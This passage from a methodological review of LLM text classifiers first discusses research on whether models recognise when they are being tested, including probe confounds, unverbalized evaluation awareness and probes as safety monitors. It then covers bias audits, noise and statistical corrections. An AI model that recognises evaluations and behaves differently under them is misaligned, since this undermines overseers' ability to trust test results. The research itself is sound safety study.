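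Devbunova separated purpose from format, but studied linear probes, like those of Pecher and colleagues, instead of the labels that models give. Such a probe turns a layer's activations *h*, here for the last token of a prompt, into a probability:

$$p(\text{test} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training on labelled prompts sets the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* and leaves the model unchanged. In earlier studies, the test prompts mostly looked like benchmark questions and the real prompts mostly looked like chat, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format. Those studies treated accurate probes as evidence that models internally represent being tested.

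Devbunova's design fills all four combinations:

| Format | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue test | Real first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

The usual comparison uses only the top left and bottom right cells. Devbunova took 1,076 prompts for each cell and matched their lengths, because the chat messages had been less than half as long. For the top right cell, DeepSeek-V3 picked out the real requests that would work as benchmark questions and rewrote them. For instance, a request for help with a wine stain could become a four-option question about stain removal. The rewritten prompts kept the content and didn't mention a test.

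One probe was trained on the usual two cells. A second was trained on all four, so that format no longer predicted the label in its training data. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using activations from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual turns | Chat messages | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
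| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| *Correct answer* | *100* | *100* | *0* | *0* |

The first probe performs almost exactly as a format detector would. Its accuracy is 99.4 percent on the two cells it was trained on, but 51.1 percent, barely above chance, when all four cells are weighted equally. The results are nearly the same at the other layers.

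Benchmark layout affected the probe more than formal language did. When DeepSeek rewrote real requests in an academic tone but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. Some early multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included an answer. The probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of these as tests, but 94 to 95 percent after Devbunova removed the answers, perhaps because a real test question leaves the answer blank.

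### What the two probes learned

The first probe's failure doesn't show that Llama confuses format with purpose. Format and purpose predicted the label equally well in the probe's training data, so even if the model represented both, the probe would use whichever was easier to separate. Devbunova accordingly claims only that the usual probes can't show that models recognise tests, not that models fail to recognise them. These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, although the confound in the training data would affect probes on any model.

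The second probe may have learned to recognise the datasets, although Devbunova concludes that it learned to recognise purpose. All the conversational test prompts came from MuTual (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built from English listening exams for Chinese students. A typical opening is "Ma'am, you forgot your phone", preceded by "M:" for a male speaker, which hardly anyone would send to a chatbot. A probe could label all four cells correctly by recognising exam dialogue, original benchmark questions, chat messages and DeepSeek's style of writing multiple-choice questions, without representing purpose.

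Devbunova tested the second probe on the fifth of the prompts held out from training, but these came from the same four sources as the training prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how misleading such a test can be, using probes that detect malicious prompts. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset not used in training. Another classifier used the model's activations to identify which of eighteen datasets a prompt came from, with 96.6 percent accuracy.

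In a similar check, Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and they classified none of them as tests. These requests are tests by origin, like the MuTual turns, but only the MuTual turns were in the second probe's training data. Devbunova takes this result as a warning against using the probes as safety monitors. The result also suggests that the second probe did not learn a general concept of a test. Training the probe on one set of conversational tests and checking it on another would be a fairer trial.

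### Asking models about the crossed prompts

Asking a model to label the same prompts is a more direct way to learn what it relies on. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, after asking 37 to sort 500 chat transcripts from the collection by Needham and colleagues. On the transcripts, 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instruction tuning raised a model's score by 0.05 to 0.17, while ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07.

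On Devbunova's crossed prompts, most of this ability disappeared. The score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model she had probed, fell from 0.644 to 0.491. It correctly labelled over 90 percent of the original benchmark questions but almost none of the rewritten requests. So this model's labels follow format, which the probe alone could not show.

The best score on the crossed prompts was 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models. Models of that size had scored near chance on the chat transcripts, so this one was probably not better than the other models at recognizing a prompt's purpose. Its score may instead reflect some peculiarity of one dataset. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, well below chance, which means it tended to rank the real prompts as more test-like than the tests.

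The low scores partly reflect how the dataset defines the right answer. A rewritten request counts as real because its content came from a user, but no user ever sent it in that form. Nearly all prompts with four lettered options and no further context probably come from tests or exams, so a careful person might call this one a test too. Likewise, a line about a forgotten phone contains little evidence that anyone is testing a language model. The crossed prompts show clearly that these models respond to format, but they are a poor measure of how well the models could recognise a prompt's purpose when the text contains enough evidence of it.

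Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of what they call evaluation awareness across models. Only one of the fifteen correlations was significant: models that did better on the chat transcripts tended to change their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed. Success on the chat transcripts did not predict success on the crossed prompts (a correlation of −0.18), though most models scored close to chance on the crossed prompts, so noise could hide a moderate relationship. Even so, a single score for "recognising tests" would be misleading.

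### Probes that survive a change of wording

Nayan and colleagues argue that models represent the difference between tests and real use even when their answers are wrong. They trained probes on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which asks models whether a text comes from testing or deployment, then rewrote other questions from the same dataset in different ways. One type of rewrite lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but the probes' AUC was at least 0.98 for every type.

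This evidence is weaker than it seems. The change that lowered Gemma's accuracy so much was adding the same introduction to every prompt, stating that the assistant was being tested. Gemma then classified many more of the deployment texts as tests, which is reasonable given that information. The probe's input still included the original text, and the probe had been trained on the same dataset.

Probes trained on other material performed worse. The researchers built these from pairs of prompts, one setting up a test and the other real use, and took the average difference in activations as the probe's direction. On the same dataset, the best layer of each model reached an AUC between 0.60 and 0.86. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, ten Gemma models reached 0.63 to 0.75. These probes were not trained on the four datasets, so the results suggest that the models represent something beyond benchmark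 layout. But choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates the scores, and the average layer was close to chance.

A probe's score may also not match what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built similar probes for six open models, and in every model the probe separated test from real prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But across individual test prompts, the probe's score correlated at less than 0.19 with how clearly the model mentioned being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no such mention, which left little variation for any probe to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a model to add a special symbol whenever it recognised a test. None of the paper's ten linear probes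 reliably predicted the symbol.

### True statements in unfamiliar wording

The activations can also depend on surface form. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied this with statements that are true or false regardless of format. They altered the statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order or translation, then measured how well probes on ten open models could still separate true from false.

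To measure how unfamiliar a statement had become, they used perplexity. For a statement of *N* tokens *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>N</sub>,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. Unfamiliar wording generally has a higher perplexity. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, the researchers confirmed that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that text.

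For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC on simple statements was at least 0.96 with the original wording and fell steadily as perplexity rose. The researchers trained new probes on each altered version, so a mismatch between training and test wording does not fully explain the decline. The decline was even steeper when they asked the model whether each statement was true, with six examples in the prompt. It also appeared on statements made from exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

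Negating the statements had almost no effect on the more flexible, non-linear probes. Translating them into French or Spanish lowered these probes' AUC more than the small change in perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Larger models were not consistently more robust. With the non-linear probes, performance fell most for Llama 3.1 70B and least for Gemma 3 4B.

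Some of the decline may come from lost information, since enough typos in a city's name can make the city impossible to identify. Still, the results qualify Pecher and colleagues' finding that probes in the middle layers did almost as well without instructions. Pecher and colleagues varied the prompt template around the text, whereas Haller and colleagues changed the text itself. Badly misspelled insults may therefore hurt a toxicity classifier's performance more than a badly written prompt does, and a better readout might not fix that.

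### What internal evidence can add

Probes are most useful for finding out where a classifier fails. If a probe separates toxic from harmless comments well but the model's labels are close to chance, the model has the relevant information, and a clearer prompt or a different readout may help. If probes fail too, rewording the prompt is less promising, although the model could still hold the information in a form a linear probe can't read. The probe has to work on datasets it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it may only be detecting which website each comment came from.

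Researchers can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the answers change. Nayan and colleagues did this at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model's AUC on the chat transcripts fell by 0.123, compared with a change of 0.009 for a random direction. The model evidently uses something along that direction to sort the transcripts. It remains unclear whether it uses a prompt's purpose or only its test-like format, because the experiment changed the model's activations but left purpose and format linked in the transcripts.

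## Testing a classifier and correcting what it measures

Edited texts can show which features of form change a classifier's labels. A user needs human labels on a random sample to measure how far those features distort the final result, such as the share of toxic comments or a trend over time.

### An audit with edited texts

The audit starts with a list of plausible cues, such as quotation marks, dialect, length, file format or a word that recurs in false positives. Cues that are more common in one of the groups being compared deserve the most attention. For example, second-person words distorted Yue and Vance's trend because these words are more common deep in a thread.

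The user next edits each text to change its form but keep its content. For example, "You can park behind the library" becomes "They can park behind the library", and someone checks that the correct label has not changed. The user then counts how many of the classifier's labels switched in each direction. Yue and Vance labelled originals and edits together in shuffled order, so that a change in the service from one day to the next would not look like an effect of the edit.

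A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score perfectly on those pairs, so the audit also needs edits that keep the form but change the content that determines the label, such as "You park like an idiot". Moving a definition to another label name, as Mishra and colleagues did, serves the same purpose for a codebook.

Crossing the two kinds of edit separates their effects. Suppose a classifier labels these percentages of each group toxic:

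| | With "you" | With "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 25 | 5 |
| Insults | 90 | 70 |

Content makes a 65-point difference in both columns, and the pronoun makes a 20-point difference in both rows. If every insult in the test set said "you" and no harmless comment did, the user would see only the 90 and the 5, and would attribute the whole 85-point difference to content. Devbunova's crossed prompts revealed the same kind of confound in tests of evaluation awareness.

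Edited texts can be unnatural, so the audit should also compare error rates on ordinary human-labelled texts with and without each cue. It should count false positives and missed cases separately. For example, with 200 harmless comments in each group, false-positive rates of 12 and 30 percent differ by 18 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points. The difference may come from something that accompanies the cue, so the edited texts are still necessary.

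### Noise between identical runs

The last step is to send the same requests again, because some labels change even when the prompt stays the same. This happens even at temperature 0 because computers round when they add many numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware. Çelebi and Penczynski explain that this can change the chosen token when the top candidates are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in the probabilities and found it negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so the texts whose labels change are mostly borderline.

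Noise differs a lot between setups. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel their sample in a later batch, 2.4 percent of its labels changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same judging tasks with two small OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), models judged whether software tests pass and fail unpredictably, and up to 25 percent of the labels differed between repetitions. For GPT-4o, asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples at least doubled the differences.

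*LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran each of five models five times at temperature 0. The standard deviation of their scores never exceeded 0.008, although changes in individual labels between runs may have cancelled each other out.

Running the final prompt twice with the settings of the real job gives a usable baseline for how often labels change between runs. The number of runs belongs next to the result, because each extra run gives a text's label another chance to change. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8 to 12 percent of labels changed, but those studies repeated each request 30 to 50 times.

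### Sensitivity and consistency across rephrasings

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures of how much a prompt's wording matters. The user has a language model rephrase the prompt *Q* times and averages the probability of each category *c* for a text *x*:

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(c \mid x, \rho_i)$$

Here *ρ*<sub>i</sub> is one of the rephrasings. If the model returns only labels, the average is simply the share of rephrasings that led to *c*. Sensitivity measures how widely these answers spread over the *C* categories:

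$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c} \bar{p}(c \mid x)\,\ln \bar{p}(c \mid x)$$

It is 0 if every rephrasing gives the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Consistency compares two texts *x* and *x′* that belong to the same category:

$$K(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|\bar{p}(c \mid x) - \bar{p}(c \mid x')\right|$$

Suppose a classifier is run with ten rephrasings of a prompt, and it labels one insult toxic nine times and another four times. The insults' sensitivities are 0.47 and 0.97, and the consistency between them is 0.5. A user averages sensitivity over all texts, and consistency over pairs of texts within each category.

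Users can easily measure sensitivity on the texts they want to classify because it requires no gold labels, but measuring consistency does require them. Errica and colleagues suggest that when sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rephrasings cause similar mistakes throughout a category, and revising the prompt may help. Low consistency may mean that the classifier itself is the problem.

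Their results show why neither measure can replace accuracy. With thirty rephrasings of a simple prompt, Llama 3 70B had a sensitivity of only 0.043 on the seven-category Web of Science dataset, but its F1 was 0.627, so rewording hardly changed its mistakes. A program that always answered "toxic" would have perfect scores on both measures. A drop in sensitivity can accompany a real improvement. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding one example per category lowered Llama's sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 and raised its F1 from 0.569 to 0.818. Noise between identical runs also raises sensitivity, so it is worth calculating sensitivity for *Q* repetitions of one prompt too.

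### Testing whether one prompt is better

To compare two prompts on the same human-labelled texts, Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test. Of 1,000 texts, suppose 40 are right only under prompt A and 20 only under prompt B. Accuracy differs by 2 points, while 60 texts go from right to wrong or the reverse. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} \approx 6.67$$

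If the prompts were equally good, a value this large would come up about once in a hundred comparisons. Çelebi and Penczynski made many comparisons and set a threshold of one in a thousand, which requires a statistic above about 10.8, so prompt A has not proved better by their standard.

The test ignores the 940 texts that both prompts label correctly or both label incorrectly, which makes it more powerful than comparing two accuracy figures. If both prompts were right about 80 percent of the time and each had labelled a different set of 1,000 texts, a 2-point difference would be only 1.1 standard errors, compared with 2.6 when they label the same texts.

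Random noise should move about as many texts in one direction as in the other, so it adds to the 60 changes without favouring either prompt.

### Why overall agreement is not enough

Suppose 10 percent of first comments and 10 percent of deep replies are toxic, and a classifier finds 80 percent of the toxic ones in both groups. It wrongly flags 12 percent of the harmless first comments and 30 percent of the harmless deep replies. It then reports

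$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.12 = 18.8\%$$

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.30 = 35.0\%$$

The classifier has produced a rise of 16.2 points that doesn't exist. Now take another classifier that wrongly flags 21 percent of harmless comments in both groups. It reports 26.9 percent twice, and no rise. If the groups are equally large, the two classifiers have the same overall accuracy, 79.1 percent. They also have the same Cohen's kappa:

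$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.791 - 0.685}{1 - 0.685} \approx 0.34$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Neither figure depends on where in a conversation the errors fall.

Yue and Vance turn this into an exact formula. A trend or a difference between groups is a weighted sum of labels, *L*(*v*) = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>, whose weights add up to zero. For a trend with depth, comments far from the average depth weigh most. Let *Y*<sub>i</sub> be the classifier's label for comment *i* and *Z*<sub>i</sub> the human one, with 1 for toxic, and let TPR and FPR be the overall true-positive and false-positive rates. Then

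$$L(Y) - L(Z) = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} - 1)\,L(Z) + \sum_{Z_i = 0} w_i (Y_i - \mathrm{FPR}) + \sum_{Z_i = 1} w_i (Y_i - \mathrm{TPR})$$

The part with *L*(*Z*) covers errors that are equally common everywhere. As long as the classifier flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, such errors only shrink a real difference. If it flags 80 percent of toxic comments and 21 percent of harmless ones, a real difference of 10 points would be measured as 5.9. The sum over harmless comments (*Z*<sub>i</sub> = 0) measures whether false positives cluster in certain places. It accounts for all 16.2 points in the example and for 90 percent of the distortion in Haiku's depth trend.

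A user can measure this clustering by calculating the trend among only the comments that people judged harmless. Yue and Vance call this a placebo statistic, because no trend should appear there if false positives are unrelated to depth. For Haiku, it was +1.02 points per reply level. Borderline comments might be more common deep in a thread, so a human comparison is useful. A single rater judged against the others had a slope of only +0.01.

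A classifier can agree closely with human labels and still distort a trend. Yue and Vance prove that on their news comments, where the crowd's labels give a depth trend of −0.12 points per level, a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65. Reaching those extremes would require errors on exactly the comments that most affect the trend, and ordinary classifiers don't err that way. In six of the seven sets of comments, labelers with a higher kappa tended to distort the trend less. But kappa was a poor guide to choosing among language models. Of the seven models that Yue and Vance set to flag as many comments as the crowd, the two Claude models agreed best with the human labels and distorted the depth trend most.

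### Correcting the result with human labels

The textbook correction divides a measured difference by TPR − FPR. This undoes the shrinking, but it also enlarges any false trend. The 16.2-point difference grows to 27.5 points, and Haiku's rise of 0.93 points per level grows to 2.02. Using each group's own error rates works in the example, giving both groups the same corrected rate of 0.10, from (18.8 − 12)/(80 − 12) and (35 − 30)/(80 − 30).

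A simpler method is to have people label a random sample from each group and subtract the classifier's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general framework in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which assumes nothing about how good the predictions are. Suppose people label 200 random deep replies and call 20 of them toxic, while the classifier flags 70. The classifier overstates toxicity by 25 points in this sample, so its rate of 35 percent for all deep replies is corrected to 10 percent. If it flags 38 of 200 random first comments and people call 20 toxic, it overstates toxicity by 9 points, and its overall rate of 18.8 percent is corrected to 9.8 percent. The correction removes the false rise in toxicity between first comments and deep replies.

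However, the classifier's labels may add little precision. In this example, the corrected figure for deep replies has a margin of about 6.6 points, while the 200 human labels alone would give 4.2. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness with a parameter that sets how much weight the predictions get, from none to full. The best weight here is about 0.2, which gives a margin of 3.9 points. That is only about 0.3 points better than the human labels alone, so a classifier this inaccurate is barely worth running for this purpose.

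Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the correction to regressions, which relate labels to features such as an author's party or a comment's depth. Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), replaces each label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

In this formula *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the human label, *ĝ*<sub>i</sub> is a prediction of it from the model's label and other features, *R*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and *π*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the researcher selected it for human labelling. About 23 percent of the flagged deep replies in the example above are toxic, so a flagged reply that nobody checked gets a value of 0.23. If people label 2 percent of replies and find a flagged one harmless, it gets 0.23 − 0.23/0.02, or about −11.3.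 This value is far outside the range 0 to 1 because the reply represents fifty similar ones, but the errors cancel on average. The researcher then runs the usual regression on these values.

The method requires that each text's probability of being selected for human labelling is known and above zero, and that *ĝ* is trained on human-labelled texts other than the one it predicts. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, surrogate labels with 90 percent accuracy gave 95 percent intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. On a toxicity dataset, the estimate from an older Google model's uncorrected labels was off by 34.8 points. With 100 human labels, DSL removed the bias, but its typical error was 4.9 points, almost the same as the 5.0 from human labels alone. The gain was larger on a misinformation dataset where the model's labels were better, with 77.6 percent correct.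 There, DSL's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from human labels alone.

None of these methods corrects individual labels, so they don't help a moderator decide which comment to remove. Choosing a prompt also requires human-labelled texts separate from those used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow when the same data are used to train and correct the predictor, and picking the best of twenty prompts on the correction data would presumably have a similar effect.

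### Choosing which comments people should label

A simple random sample wastes human effort on comments that hardly affect the trend. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, starts with a small pilot sample and fits a model that estimates each comment's probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of being toxic. It then selects further comments in four waves, with a probability that is roughly proportional to

$$|w_i|\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

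A comment with twice the weight in the trend is about twice as likely to be sent to human raters, and a comment with a toxicity probability of 0.5 is 3.6 times as likely to be sent as one with a probability of 0.02. Part of each wave is chosen at random, which protects against wrong labels that the model assigns with high confidence. Weighting each sampled comment by the inverse of its known selection probability keeps the estimated trend unbiased, whatever errors the classifier makes.

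They tested this in simulated audits of comments that already had human labels. Coverage is the percentage of 95 percent intervals that contained the value calculated from all the human labels. The width column compares the methods' interval widths at 1,000 to 8,000 labels, and a figure below 1 means Threadsafe's were narrower.

| Method | Average coverage, 250 labels | Lowest coverage, 250 labels | Threadsafe's width relative to this method |
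|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9 | 92 | – |
| DSL | 93.1 | 79 | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1 | 55 | 0.63 |
| Random human labels only | 90.3 | 59 | 0.51 |

PPI++ fell short mainly on trends with thread or article size, where a few comments largely determine the estimate and a small random sample often misses them. For an ordinary percentage, the simpler methods are probably sufficient. Yue and Vance tested their own method, partly on corpora they had used to choose its settings, although coverage held for four classifiers they had not used to develop it.

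With 1,000 human labels, the median margin of error for the depth trend was 0.54 points per level, narrow enough to rule out the rise measured with Haiku. With 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the slight fall measured with the crowd from no trend.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues measured how often uncorrected model labels mislead researchers. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only the model's labels or only the human labels showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

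Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 percent of the time, and those from the smallest about 50 percent. Random labels would have done so 53 percent of the time. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Even with an F1 of 0.93, one task had a 50 percent risk of a wrong conclusion.

The measure is strict, because it counts a result as wrong even if it only moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it. Errors were most common near that threshold but also occurred far from it. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are old, and better ones should lower the risk. But going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family lowered it only from 36.6 to 31.6 percent.

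Using only human labels protected best against false discoveries. With 100 human labels, researchers would have found a nonexistent difference about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 38 percent with uncorrected model labels. DSL and a related method also reduced false discoveries, but their rate of missing real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of uncorrected labels. Much of that increase occurs because the two methods account for uncertainty that the uncorrected analysis leaves out.

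Baumann and colleagues found that, on average, 1,000 human labels alone beat every combination of human and model labels. But in Yue and Vance's tests, DSL's intervals were clearly narrower than those from human labels alone. DSL could also use trained toxicity classifiers and each comment's place in its thread there, which probably made its predictions much better. A researcher who already has several hundred human labels should calculate the result from them alone before deciding whether the model's labels add anything.

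### What a report should state

Undisclosed choices make results from model labels easy to manipulate, even without touching the analysis. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, they still found one for 69.7 percent. They recommend fixing the models, prompts and settings in advance and publishing the results of every combination. A reader also needs the following:

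- The exact model version, date and temperature, the full prompt with its label names and definitions, the layout of the texts, and the readout, including what the program did with invalid replies.
- The share of labels that changed between identical runs, and the share that changed when the wording or layout did.
- True-positive and false-positive rates for each group in the comparison, and for texts with and without the main cues, together with the number of texts behind each rate.
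- How the human labels came about, including how the researchers selected the texts, how many people rated each one and what those people saw. In Yue and Vance's data, replies to toxic comments were 1.63 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when one rater judged each comment, and 2.39 times when all its raters voted.
- The estimate from human labels alone and the corrected estimate, both with intervals, next to the figure from the model's labels.
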